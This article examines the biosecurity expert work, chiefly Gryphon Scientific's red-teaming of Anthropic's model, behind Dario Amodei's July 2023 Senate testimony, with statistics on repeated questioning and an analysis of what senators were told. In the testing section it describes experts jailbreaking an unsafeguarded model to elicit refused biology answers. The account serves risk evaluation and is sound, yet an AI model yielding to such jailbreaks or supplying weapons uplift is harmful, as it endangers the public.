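# Biosecurity experts in AI company leaders' 2023 Senate testimony

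## What AI company leaders told the Senate in 2023

In 2023, senior figures from American AI companies testified to the United States Senate about the dangers of AI, including biological ones. On 25 July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had worked for six months with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI models could help people misuse biology. Biosecurity aims to keep dangerous organisms, and the knowledge of how to use them, away from people who would do harm with them. Amodei said that current models already showed early signs of the danger and that it could become grave within two to three years.

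Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It was founded in 2021 and, in the month of the hearing, launched Claude 2, a large language model (a system that learns from huge quantities of text to write and answer questions). Amodei is an AI researcher, so his testimony about biological weapons depended heavily on the experts. People have since disagreed about what the experts contributed. Some think they gave the warning its substance, while others think they lent respectability to a message that suited the company's business. A third view is that the experts were credible but their evidence could not support so large a claim.

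### The hearing of 25 July

Amodei spoke to the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn also attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Blumenthal wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws". Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had announced voluntary safety commitments with the White House. He welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He had already concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he hoped to build agreement on rules such as independent testing and the licensing of high-risk AI development.

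The other two witnesses were academics, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bengio pioneered much of the neural-network research behind current AI. Russell, a computer scientist, had spent a decade studying how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Both supported regulation and mentioned biological weapons. Russell wanted the government to take any system off the market if it broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Neither man opened with findings of his own on the subject.

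Before testifying, the three witnesses stood and swore to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". The official record notes only that they took an oath; the wording comes from Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. Amodei was therefore under oath when he described the biosecurity study. None of the experts testified, and Amodei named none of them in his written or spoken statement. The senators got the biological finding secondhand, from the head of the company that had asked for the work.

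### Why Amodei singled out biology

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon they would arrive. Short-term risks, from existing or imminent systems, were bias, invasions of privacy, copyright infringement and misinformation. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, as models became much better at science and engineering and people could misuse them to cause large-scale destruction. He placed biological, chemical and nuclear misuse in this group, along with cyberattacks. Long-term risks concerned increasingly autonomous systems and, at the extreme, the possibility that one could threaten humanity as a whole.

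He asked the subcommittee to concentrate on medium-term risks. Short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress was already considering proposals about them. He thought the long-term risks were potentially real but so abstract that lawmakers would find them hard to grasp, and he suggested approaching them indirectly, by practising on nearer dangers. He considered the misuse of biology near and serious enough to justify legislation, and in his spoken remarks he called it "an alarming combination of imminence and severity".

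Amodei based the dates on how fast the power of AI systems was growing. He wrote that one can roughly measure that power by multiplying the number of chips that train a system, the speed of those chips, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates imply growth of between sixfold and twentyfold a year, which comes to a factor of about 30 over two years at the slow end and 8,000 over three years at the fast end. These figures measure what goes into a model, and Amodei offered no curve linking them to skill at biology. For that link he relied on his general experience that larger models do more, and on what the experts had seen.

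He also addressed why anyone who believed all this would build the technology. He answered that the benefits could be profound, that America's adversaries would not give up AI if America did, and that the best remedies for powerful AI often require powerful AI. He wrote that a company at the frontier could see dangers coming and warn about them, "as I'm doing today".

### The biology claim, written and spoken

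Amodei said that certain stages in causing biological harm require knowledge that a person cannot find on Google or in a textbook and that normally takes specialised expertise. Anthropic and its collaborators found that current models could supply some of this knowledge, but with gaps and errors. Amodei extrapolated that if models kept improving at the present rate, there was a substantial risk that they would be able to supply all of it in two to three years, which would give many more people the technical means for a large-scale attack.

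Uplift is the extra ability that an AI model gives a person beyond the baseline, which is what people can achieve without the model, for example with an internet search. Amodei was making a claim about the baseline when he asserted that the knowledge was missing from Google and textbooks. A model that supplies missing knowledge gives real uplift, but it gives little or none if a determined searcher could have found the knowledge anyway, even if the model's answers look alarming. Amodei did not describe any comparison between people who had a model and people who did not.

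The method he described was red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful results. Red teaming can show what a model can produce, but it does not by itself show how much that output would help someone.

Amodei made the claim twice, in writing and aloud, and the wording differs.

| | Prepared statement | Spoken statement |
|---|---|---|
| What the hard-to-find knowledge is for | "the use of biology to create harm" | "bioweapons production" |
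| How well current models supply it | in part, "but incompletely and unreliably" | in part, "albeit incompletely and unreliably" |
| What he took this for | "the first, nascent signs of risk" | "the first nascent signs of danger" |
| In two to three years | a substantial risk that models supply all of it, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | the same substantial risk, with no condition |
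| The result | more people "with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack | "many more actors" enabled to carry out such attacks |

Most of these changes only shortened the text for speaking, but the missing condition matters more. Amodei's written testimony predicted the danger only if no one acted. He left that condition out when he spoke, and a listener could reasonably have taken him to mean that the danger was coming whatever anyone did. He did go straight on to describe Anthropic's own precautions and ask for legislation, and he restored the condition near the end of the hearing. He told Hawley that Congress should aim at 2025 and 2026, with "some chance of 2024", and that without restraints in place by then "we're going to have a really bad time". Anyone who wants to hold him to his forecast should use the conditional version.

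The last row of the table also matters, because carrying out an attack takes materials, somewhere to work, and intent as well as technical capability.

The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) omits some of Amodei's qualifications. Its quotation from him stops just before the words about incomplete and unreliable help. It does report that Amodei said AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon and called this a "medium-term" risk.

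Amodei's prepared statement included details that he left out of his spoken testimony. He offered senators a fuller private briefing, since he was describing the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". He wrote that Anthropic had briefed officials and private research institutes and that all of them found the results disquieting, but aloud he mentioned only the officials. He also explained the company's precautions, which he mentioned aloud but did not describe. Anthropic had trained its models further to make them less likely to answer potentially harmful biological questions, and it had built systems to detect and stop users who broke its rules. In both versions he said that Anthropic was piloting a process for telling other AI companies about such risks.

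### What he asked Congress to do

Amodei made three requests, and none of them was specific to biology.

- Secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips, through the chips, to the trained models on company servers. Frontier developers, his own included, should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards so that nobody can steal a model.
- Set up a testing and auditing regime. New and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests during development and again before release, with national security risks such as the misuse of biology first in line. The White House commitments already included testing of this kind, and he wanted legislation to make it compulsory for all such models and to set a standard they must meet. He conceded that this might slow AI development substantially, and that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".
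- Pay for the science of measurement, because nobody yet knew how to test these systems well. He proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to oversee the work, and he supported a planned public research facility, the National AI Research Resource.

He presented the three proposals as a package. A secure supply chain would protect America's lead, the lead would allow the country to impose strict rules on its own companies, and better measurement would give those rules some content. He added in his spoken testimony that third parties and national security experts in government should run some of the tests. He had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones wider powers, provided it happened fast.

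Towards the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said Amodei had told him in conversation how Anthropic tested its model with specialists over many months. He thought Amodei might also have mentioned a company that gave the same task to graduate students, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei declined to criticise any company. He said the key in biology had been "to have world experts and to zero in on a few things". He agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he cared more that the testing process could change, because a test that looks reliable today may later turn out to have been unreliable.

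The hearing then turned to what the participants called "open source" models. These are more exactly called open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about one such model, LLaMA. Amodei thought the open-weight models released so far carried relatively limited risks, and he saw room for small and medium-sized ones, but he worried about where they were heading. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, cut off a user, or change what the model will do. It can do none of this once the parameters are public. This mattered for the biology claim because Anthropic's safeguards protected only its own models. Someone intent on harm could instead use a powerful enough open-weight model, if one existed. Bengio agreed, and suggested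 that government define what counts as a dangerous system and require careful evaluation before release.

### Matheny in March and Altman in May

Amodei said in his prepared statement that Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had already mentioned "some similar concerns" in Senate testimony on 8 March 2023. Anthropic's six-month study can only have been some weeks old at that point, so the concern was circulating before the company had results to report. This is slight evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the concern, but it does not confirm the study's results.

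Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had testified before the same subcommittee on 16 May, ten weeks before Amodei. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he described OpenAI as founded on the belief that safe AI offers tremendous possibilities. He told the senators that OpenAI had held back GPT-4, then its newest model, for more than six months to test and improve it with help from external experts, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

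Altman cited his testers to show that OpenAI had taken care before a release. Amodei told the senators about a worrying finding his experts had made about the technology. Using outside experts this way demands more of the speaker, because listeners can reasonably ask to see the finding.

Much of the questioning in May was about other subjects. Hawley asked whether language models could help campaigns or foreign governments to steer voters, and Altman replied that manipulation and one-on-one disinformation were among his areas of greatest concern, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Asked about legal liability, he said that a very new technology needs a new framework. He wanted the United States to lead efforts towards some international arrangement, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, said he could not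 recall large corporations coming before senators to plead for regulation.

### The closed forum of 6 December

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, so in the autumn he and three colleagues ran nine private "AI Insight Forums". Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) previewed the last two, both on 6 December. The eighth was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". According to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), the organisers asked participants for written statements of up to five pages beforehand. Several of these are public.

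*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists seventeen participants. Bengio and Russell returned. Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, and OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness. This time the participants also included a biosecurity specialist, Rocco Casagrande, executive chairman of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The sceptics included Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

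In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked whether people could use AI "to more easily create a deadly novel pathogen", and he listed the pros and cons of releasing model weights first among the day's likely topics. He then gave each participant thirty seconds to state a probability of doom and a probability of hope. Russell told Miller afterwards that the people who put the probability of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. Omaar recalled a discussion of whether alarm about AI was sincere or a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry or some of its firms shape regulation to serve their own interests. Other attendees said that the group quickly rejected the capture theory. However, two frontier developers were in the room, and Miller was relying on what participants chose to pass on.

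Neither developer's statement cited biosecurity specialists. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) mentioned bioweapons once, as an example of deliberate misuse, while explaining the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic had published in September to tie its safeguards to its models' capabilities. He did not mention the six-month study. The outsiders he cited were senior British officials who wanted other companies to adopt similar policies. He wrote twice that existing systems did not pose "an imminent concern". This was technically consistent with what Amodei had said in July, when he placed the grave threat two to three years away, but the emphasis had shifted considerably.

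Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, treated the subject more formally, listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one of his team's four priority areas, alongside persuasion, cybersecurity and models that act on their own. He wanted to take the debate on catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements" but reported none. The advisory body he described would draw its expertise from inside OpenAI.

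Little can be concluded from the omission, because the statements were short, the forum covered far more than biology, and Casagrande was there to speak for himself. But it does mean that Amodei's July testimony, in which a company based a specific public warning on the work of biosecurity experts, was not typical of developers' evidence to the Senate that year.

Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, complained that people who predict the end of humanity from AI often do so with "minimal or no data", and that such talk could lead to misguided regulation. He was criticizing claims about extinction, but his demand for data also applies to Amodei's smaller claim about biological attacks. Schumer (2023), the chairman, listed four points of agreement in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, none of them about biological weapons. One was that competition in the open-source community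 could help make AI safer, provided that leading developers took a more open approach. This view contrasts with the worries that Amodei and Bengio had voiced in July.

The consultant, Rocco Casagrande, gave the fullest account of the biological risk. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he wrote that Anthropic had originally approached his firm to red-team its models, and that Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February. This fits the task and dates of the study Amodei described to the subcommittee, though Amodei had not named anyone involved. Casagrande said that the models' abilities had surprised and dismayed him. He also acknowledged that no one had yet run a large enough comparison to establish how much a model would help someone with bad intentions beyond conventional sources of information.

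## What the biosecurity experts tested and found

Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, advised governments and companies on biosafety, biosecurity and emergency preparedness. Deloitte (2024), the professional services firm that bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets in April 2024, credited it in a press release with two decades of helping senior people in government and business assess new technologies. Deloitte had an interest in praising its acquisition, but Gryphon had been in business since 2005, according to Deloitte's website, and had a reputation long before any AI company needed its help. Casagrande is a biochemist and a former United Nations weapons inspector, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

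Casagrande told the December forum that Gryphon's staff for its AI work had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. People with that training can judge whether an answer about dangerous biology is right, which few AI researchers can do. Amodei called his collaborators "world-class", but this is harder to check because neither he nor Casagrande listed the people who did the testing.

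Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had "hired" Gryphon, so the firm was almost certainly paid. Neither Semafor nor Casagrande gave a sum, and Casagrande wrote only that he was glad the leading AI companies had engaged his firm. By December Gryphon was working with several developers, some large and some niche. It therefore had a commercial interest in AI companies continuing to worry about biology, as any consultant has in the importance of its speciality.

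Semafor tied Gryphon to the study in November. In its own account, published the day after the hearing, Anthropic mentioned only "top biosecurity experts", so it may have used others as well. Casagrande was summarising ten months of work with more than one developer, so some of what he described may have happened after July or with another company's model. The reconstruction below combines the two accounts and is most reliable where they overlap.

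### How the experts tested the model

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) appeared on 26 July, the day after the hearing. It presents the biology study as a trial run for a method the company hoped to repeat in other areas of national security.

The experts and Anthropic's staff began by writing threat models, which describe how harm could occur. They set out what kind of information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to do harm, and how accurate an AI model would have to be, and how often, before its answers became dangerous. They did this first because a single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. Someone who wants to cause harm usually needs many correct pieces of information that fit together, and a model that supplies one of them may be no more useful than an encyclopedia.

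The experts then spent more than 150 hours with the model over six months, or about six hours a week. The total is a little less than one person's full-time work for a month. Amodei called the study "intensive". Anthropic estimated that specialists need more than 100 hours to find out what a model can do in a field, and the project exceeded that minimum by about half. It was a serious study of one model by people who knew the subject, but it was small by the standards of a scientific trial.

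Anthropic gave the experts a version of the model that the public could not use, through a secure private interface. It lacked the tools that monitor users and enforce the rules on Anthropic's public service. The experts also learned to jailbreak the model, which means wording requests so that it answers questions it would otherwise refuse. This suggests that its training still made it refuse some requests. Testing without the public safeguards was sensible, because safeguards can fail and a thief who stole the model would not face them. But the results show what the model could produce, and an ordinary user of Claude that summer would have had a harder time getting the same answers.

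According to Casagrande, Gryphon wrote several dozen questions covering the whole route to a biological weapon, from early planning to use, and aimed them at gaps in knowledge that could stop someone along the way. This was a good choice because the answers showed whether the model could help someone past those gaps, which a general biology exam would not have shown.

Casagrande reported that the models could give useful, accurate and detailed information about every stage. He said they could help experienced scientists with parts of the task that scientific training does not cover, and help people with less training make choices and solve problems that a specialist would handle alone. One member of his team, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, found that the models could deal with common laboratory problems at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. This finding is one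 specialist's opinion about a narrow area.

Anthropic's own summary was less alarming than Casagrande's sentence about every stage. The company wrote that models could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level", infrequently in most of the areas studied but often in others. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can be helpful at every stage and still fail most of the time at many of them.

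Gryphon's staff knew which gaps to probe and could recognise a correct answer, whereas a novice would often not know what to ask or whether to believe the reply. The study therefore comes closer to measuring the most help a model could give than the help a typical ill-intentioned user would get.

Anthropic also used the experts' work in its safeguards. The company found that fairly simple changes in training made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of biology. It built filters using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to make it harder for a user to collect a series of expert-level answers. It had added both to its public model by the time it published its account. Anthropic wrote that the training changes "meaningfully reduce" harmful output but gave no measurements, so outsiders could not tell how well the protections worked.

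Gryphon later did a second project for Anthropic, which did not involve testing a model. It held workshops with more than twenty biosecurity experts to collect their views on which kinds of misuse most needed preventing and which gaps in knowledge currently stand in the way. The experts looked beyond weapons to harms such as damage to ecosystems and to the part of the economy that depends on biology. Casagrande did not date the workshops, and Amodei did not mention them in his testimony.

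### Why the experts repeated their questions

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Gryphon therefore asked the models each question at least ten times. Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes or invented answers, but got almost all the questions right at least sometimes and some critical ones right nearly always.

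Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model is right. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a model that answers a question correctly a proportion *p* of the time, the standard error over *n* attempts is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At a true success rate of 50%, ten attempts give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a score of five out of ten could easily come from a model whose true rate is 35% or 65%.

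A model can answer almost every question correctly "at least sometimes" and still have a fairly low success rate on many of them. If it has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, it has a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. The finding that some critical answers were nearly always right is more informative, because a model with a low success rate would very rarely score nine or ten out of ten.

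Amodei's forecast depended on whether models were improving, and ten attempts per model would have been too few to measure that reliably. The measured difference between an old model and a new one includes sampling error from both. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of that difference is about 22 percentage points, so a tester could miss a real improvement from 40% to 60%.

Gryphon and the developers dealt with this by testing versions of the models that simulated how models had performed several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. At a true success rate of 50%, 10,000 attempts give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for one question and about 0.7 for the difference between two versions. Casagrande may have meant 10,000 attempts in total rather than for each question. Each question would then have had up to about 800 attempts,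 and the standard error would still be under 2 points, small enough to detect a modest improvement.

Casagrande wrote that the earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer. He concluded that the next generation of models, which might arrive as soon as 2024, would make fewer of these mistakes. He also thought the study had come at a unique moment, because a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk low, as models did not yet understand scientific concepts. If the study had been done a year later, models that could truly help someone misuse biology might already have been available.

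This comparison is the best evidence of a trend in either account, but it has some gaps. Casagrande gave no scores, so outsiders cannot work out how steep the improvement was or whether it was slowing down. He also did not explain how the developers simulated the earlier models or who marked the answers. If each of a dozen questions had 10,000 attempts, there were at least 120,000 answers for every version, and an expert spending one minute on each would need 2,000 hours. In that case, software must have done most of the marking, and its accuracy would affect the result. Anthropic did list automated tests, built from expert knowledge, among the aims of such projects.

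Repeating the same questions also cannot make up for having too few of them. After 10,000 attempts, a tester knows almost exactly how well a model answers a dozen or so questions, but the experts have to judge whether those questions represent everything an attacker would need to know.

It is also unclear whether Amodei had this result when he testified. Anthropic's July post does not mention a test of earlier versions. It mentions "indications that the models are more capable as they get larger", a weaker statement that points in the same direction. Anthropic expected that access to other software tools could further improve the models' performance in biology.

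### From "often wrong" to "dangerous soon"

The study found frequent errors but was still the basis for a grave warning. Some simple arithmetic, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the argument clearer.

Suppose a task needs ten pieces of information, a person gets all ten from a model, and one wrong answer ruins the attempt. If the answers are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the others right, the chance of success is the accuracy of a single answer raised to the tenth power. The last column shows the opposite extreme, where the answers are either all right or all wrong.

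| Accuracy of each answer | Chance that all ten are right, if independent | Chance that all ten are right, if they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 80% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

In the middle column, a model that improves from 80% to 95% on each question looks only somewhat better to someone reading its answers one at a time, but its chance of getting all ten right rises more than fivefold. A model that still makes many mistakes can therefore seem reassuring when it is fairly close to being reliable enough, which is the best reason to take an early warning seriously.

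By the same arithmetic, safeguards that are far from perfect could make a large difference. A filter or a change in training that brought the accuracy of each answer back down from 95% to 80% would reduce the chance of complete success from 60% to 11%. This helps to explain why Amodei's written forecast applied only if nobody put such safeguards in place.

The illustration goes wrong in several ways, and they do not all point in the same direction.

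In practice, answers are not independent, because a model that understands one part of a subject is likely to do well on neighbouring parts. The truth therefore probably lies somewhere between the middle and right-hand columns. If the answers are strongly linked, it lies closer to the right, where the unreliable model is already more capable and improvement brings a smaller jump. That would give more reason to worry about the present and less reason to expect a sudden change.

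The experts also found that accuracy differs from question to question. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on nine questions and 10% of the time on the tenth. If its answers are independent, it will get all ten right only 9% of the time. Its average accuracy is about 90%, and a model with that accuracy on every question would get all ten right 35% of the time. An average score can therefore hide the one thing a model cannot do, and if later models improve everywhere except there, the danger grows much more slowly than one would expect from the average.

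The model's usefulness also depends on the user. An expert who can recognise a good answer needs the model to be right only occasionally, since he can keep asking until it is, while a beginner may miss an error and carry it into the next step. But real work allows some trial and error, so one wrong answer need not ruin the effort. Anthropic later ran a small controlled study in which a newer model gave novices some uplift, but even the highest-scoring plan by a participant who had used it contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail.

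Information does not remove every barrier to making a biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, told Semafor that each stage of such work needs different, highly trained people. She said models cannot replace the tacit knowledge that comes from working in a laboratory, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily pass on in writing. This knowledge matters a great deal in biology, she said, because the raw material is so fragile. Casagrande's postdoctoral colleague had found that models could help with laboratory problems, which suggests that the line between written and practical knowledge is not fixed. Still, good advice about a failed experiment does not give someone the skill to carry it out.

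Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also complained that people tend to imagine the future of a technology as "linear and straightforward". She was speaking generally, but Amodei had used nearly the same expression at the hearing, when he based his forecast on "a straightforward extrapolation". The arithmetic above shows why a small gain in accuracy could matter a lot, but not whether or when that gain will come. To predict that, Amodei needed to know how accurate the models were on the hardest steps, how quickly that accuracy was rising, and how high it had to go. The experts had evidence on the first two, but neither they nor Anthropic published figures for any of the three. The forecast of two to three years was therefore a judgement informed by unpublished tests, and no outsider could have derived it from what Amodei, Anthropic and Casagrande made public.

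### Which caveats reached the senators

Amodei's testimony, Anthropic's post and Casagrande's statement seem to describe largely the same work, but they differ in what they concede.

| | Amodei's testimony, 25 July | Anthropic's post, 26 July | Casagrande's statement, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main finding | Current models can fill in some of the difficult steps | Models sometimes give expert-level knowledge; the help they give an attacker is "likely small today" but growing fairly fast | Models can give useful and accurate information about every stage; earlier versions did worse |
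| Reliability | "incompletely and unreliably" | Expert-level answers infrequent in most areas, frequent in others | Frequent mistakes and inventions; almost all questions right at least sometimes, some critical ones nearly always |
| Time frame | Substantial risk within two to three years that models supply everything missing | Two to three years, "rather than five or more" | Fewer errors in the next generation, perhaps in 2024; models that truly help might exist by then |
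| Stated limits | Gives only coarse detail; the written forecast assumes no adequate safeguards; the science of testing is in its infancy | Details too sensitive to publish; experts tested without the public safeguards; comparison with a search engine still to come | Red teaming alone cannot show whether the knowledge is enough, or whether a model supplies it better than other tools; no large comparison yet |

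The senators heard that current models were unreliable and that safeguards could avert the danger, but not that Anthropic thought the present effect was probably small. Amodei spoke of "the first nascent signs of danger", which indicates an early stage but not how much the danger already mattered. Anthropic published its plainer assessment on its website a day later. There was little reason to leave it out of the testimony, since it would have taken only a few words, revealed nothing sensitive, and helped senators distinguish the finding about current models from the forecast about future ones.

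Amodei also did not tell the subcommittee that the experts had worked without the public safeguards. He did say that Anthropic had introduced protections after discovering the risk, so an attentive listener could have guessed that the tests came first. But a senator might also have supposed that anyone with a Claude account could have got the same answers during the study. He did not give the number of hours either, so the subcommittee had only the word "intensive" by which to judge the scale of the work.

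Amodei said without qualification that some of the knowledge was missing from Google and textbooks, but the other two accounts do not support that much confidence. The next day Anthropic wrote that it thought models could speed up an attacker compared with internet access alone, and it called measuring this against a search engine "a very important experiment" for the future. Casagrande, whose staff were in the best position to know, told the December forum that red teaming could not settle the question.

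Amodei was also less cautious when answering questions. In his prepared testimony, he forecast "a substantial risk". When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Amodei referred back to the biological risks he had described as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". A one-in-four chance of a catastrophe would be a substantial risk, but few people would call it likely. The senators heard both wordings, but the prepared one is the fairer guide to what Amodei believed because he was answering off the cuff.

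At the July hearing, Amodei also left out some of the more alarming findings. He did not mention that models answered some critical questions correctly nearly every time, or that earlier versions had done measurably worse, though he may not have known the second result by then. Casagrande also expected faster progress than Amodei, whose time frame was two to three years. While discussing a small planning experiment with the RAND Corporation, Casagrande said he thought that, unless someone acted to prevent it, the models of 2024 would no longer make errors often enough to spoil a long scientific plan. Anthropic therefore did not exaggerate a mild finding from its consultants.

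Senators who accepted Amodei's offer of a private briefing could have asked him about all of this. Casagrande's own account came nineteen weeks after the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the July hearing includes the three witnesses' prepared statements and a newspaper article Hawley submitted about workers in Kenya, but nothing from Gryphon.

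## The case that the experts gave the warning substance

When a language model writes a confident page of biology, the people who built it usually cannot tell whether the page is correct, whether anyone could have found the same information in a library, or whether it would help a person do harm. The case for Anthropic's study is that a developer that suspects its product could help people make weapons has to ask someone who understands weapons. On this view, Anthropic acted responsibly when it brought in specialists, gave them months with the model, added safeguards in response and told the government.

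Amodei explained why he needed specialists more clearly a week after the hearing than he had during it. In an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in August 2023, he told Dwarkesh Patel that people could get a model to say all sorts of frightening things about biology. They could often have found the same things with a search engine, so these answers did not particularly worry him, and he thought they distracted people from the real danger. He worried about the smaller set of steps the specialists had looked for, where a search engine was little help.

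Experts are useful partly because they can rule out false alarms. An amateur could have collected many alarming answers from any chatbot of 2023, but a senator would have had no way of knowing which ones mattered.

The warning also combined two judgments, each made by people with relevant experience. The specialists judged what current models could do in biology. The forecast also depended on how fast models improve, a subject on which Amodei had some authority. He wrote in his prepared statement that he was one of the researchers who first documented the smooth, rapid improvement of AI systems, at OpenAI in 2018. Neither a biologist nor an AI researcher could have made the forecast alone. The warning is weakest on how reliable a model must become before it is dangerous, because neither kind of experience is enough to judge that.

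In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Bengio says that research on defences against dangerous AI must bring together AI researchers and experts in national security and biological and chemical weapons. He adds that the organisations doing this work should not be for-profit, because making money is a different goal from defending humanity. He was discussing countermeasures and did not criticise Anthropic's study, but his reasoning supports using specialists more than it supports letting a company control them.

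### World experts and graduate students

When Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, he saw "an enormous difference" between Anthropic's biosecurity experts and the graduate students another company had reportedly used. He pointed out that the law required neither.

Nobody named the other company, so the comparison is an anecdote about unidentified testers and cannot show that Anthropic's testing was better than its competitors'.

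Amodei replied that he agreed "spiritually" and said the story showed how a well-meant test can mislead the people who run it. The solution in biology had been to turn to world experts, but he thought other fields might need something else. He compared the situation to the first years of flight, when people looking at a large machine had little idea how to tell whether it would crash.

His point about bad tests is the best argument for paying for expertise. An inexperienced tester may ask the wrong questions, get harmless answers and report that a model is safe. The same tester may also be impressed by fluent nonsense and report a danger that does not exist. A specialist is less likely to make either mistake.

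Graduate students might still be the better choice for using the model in tests. Amodei's forecast was about many more people becoming able to carry out attacks, and most of those people would not be world experts. To measure how much a model helps them, a company would need to test people with modest training and have specialists mark the results. Blumenthal's comparison is a good guide to who should do the marking, but it doesn't cover who should use the model.

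A few minutes later, Blumenthal called red teaming an example of why voluntary, unspecific commitments were not enough, since companies under economic pressure can cut corners. He saw Anthropic's care in choosing testers as a reason to require the same care from other companies.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

Blumenthal could not check the biology himself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem. A novice, in his sense, has no opinions on the subject solid enough to test an expert against, but still has to decide whom to believe. Goldman distinguishes real experts, who know many truths about a field and can use them to answer new questions, from people who are only reputed to be experts. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to tell them apart, but doesn't claim the list is complete.

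Goldman was writing about a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. The senators heard only one side, and heard it secondhand, so they had less to go on than that novice.

| Goldman's kinds of evidence | What the senators had on 25 July |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how well they answer a rival's | A summary by Amodei, with no biosecurity specialist present and no opponent |
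| Agreement from other experts | Unnamed officials and research institutes who found the results disquieting, and a mention of Matheny |
| Appraisals by people qualified to judge, including formal credentials | Amodei's description of the specialists as "world-class" |
| Interests and biases | Amodei's position was obvious, but he did not describe his company's arrangement with the specialists |
| Track records | Nothing about the specialists' earlier judgements |

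Of the information missing from Amodei's testimony, the experts' credentials would have been the easiest to supply. Goldman treats a degree or professional qualification as a sign that established authorities in a field have tested and approved someone. If Amodei had named Gryphon, a senator's staff could have looked up the firm's history in an afternoon. Instead, the senators had to trust his opinion of the specialists, and he was nearly a novice in biosecurity himself. He may have had good reasons for withholding the name, such as a confidentiality agreement, but he gave none, and Casagrande described the work under his own name that December.

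Agreement, the list's second item, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman uses probability theory to show that an additional expert's agreement does not always make a claim more credible. If expert X believes a claim, expert Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A devoted follower who repeats whatever X believes adds nothing, however often X is right. Neither does someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same for X's true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

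The officials Anthropic briefed may have been reflectors in this sense, since they were reacting to a briefing from the company that had commissioned the study. If the same briefing would have worried them even if the specialists had been wrong, their reaction was not further evidence. An official who knew about weapons programmes from classified work might have caught an error, so that official's worry would count for more. Amodei did not say whether any of them had checked the findings.

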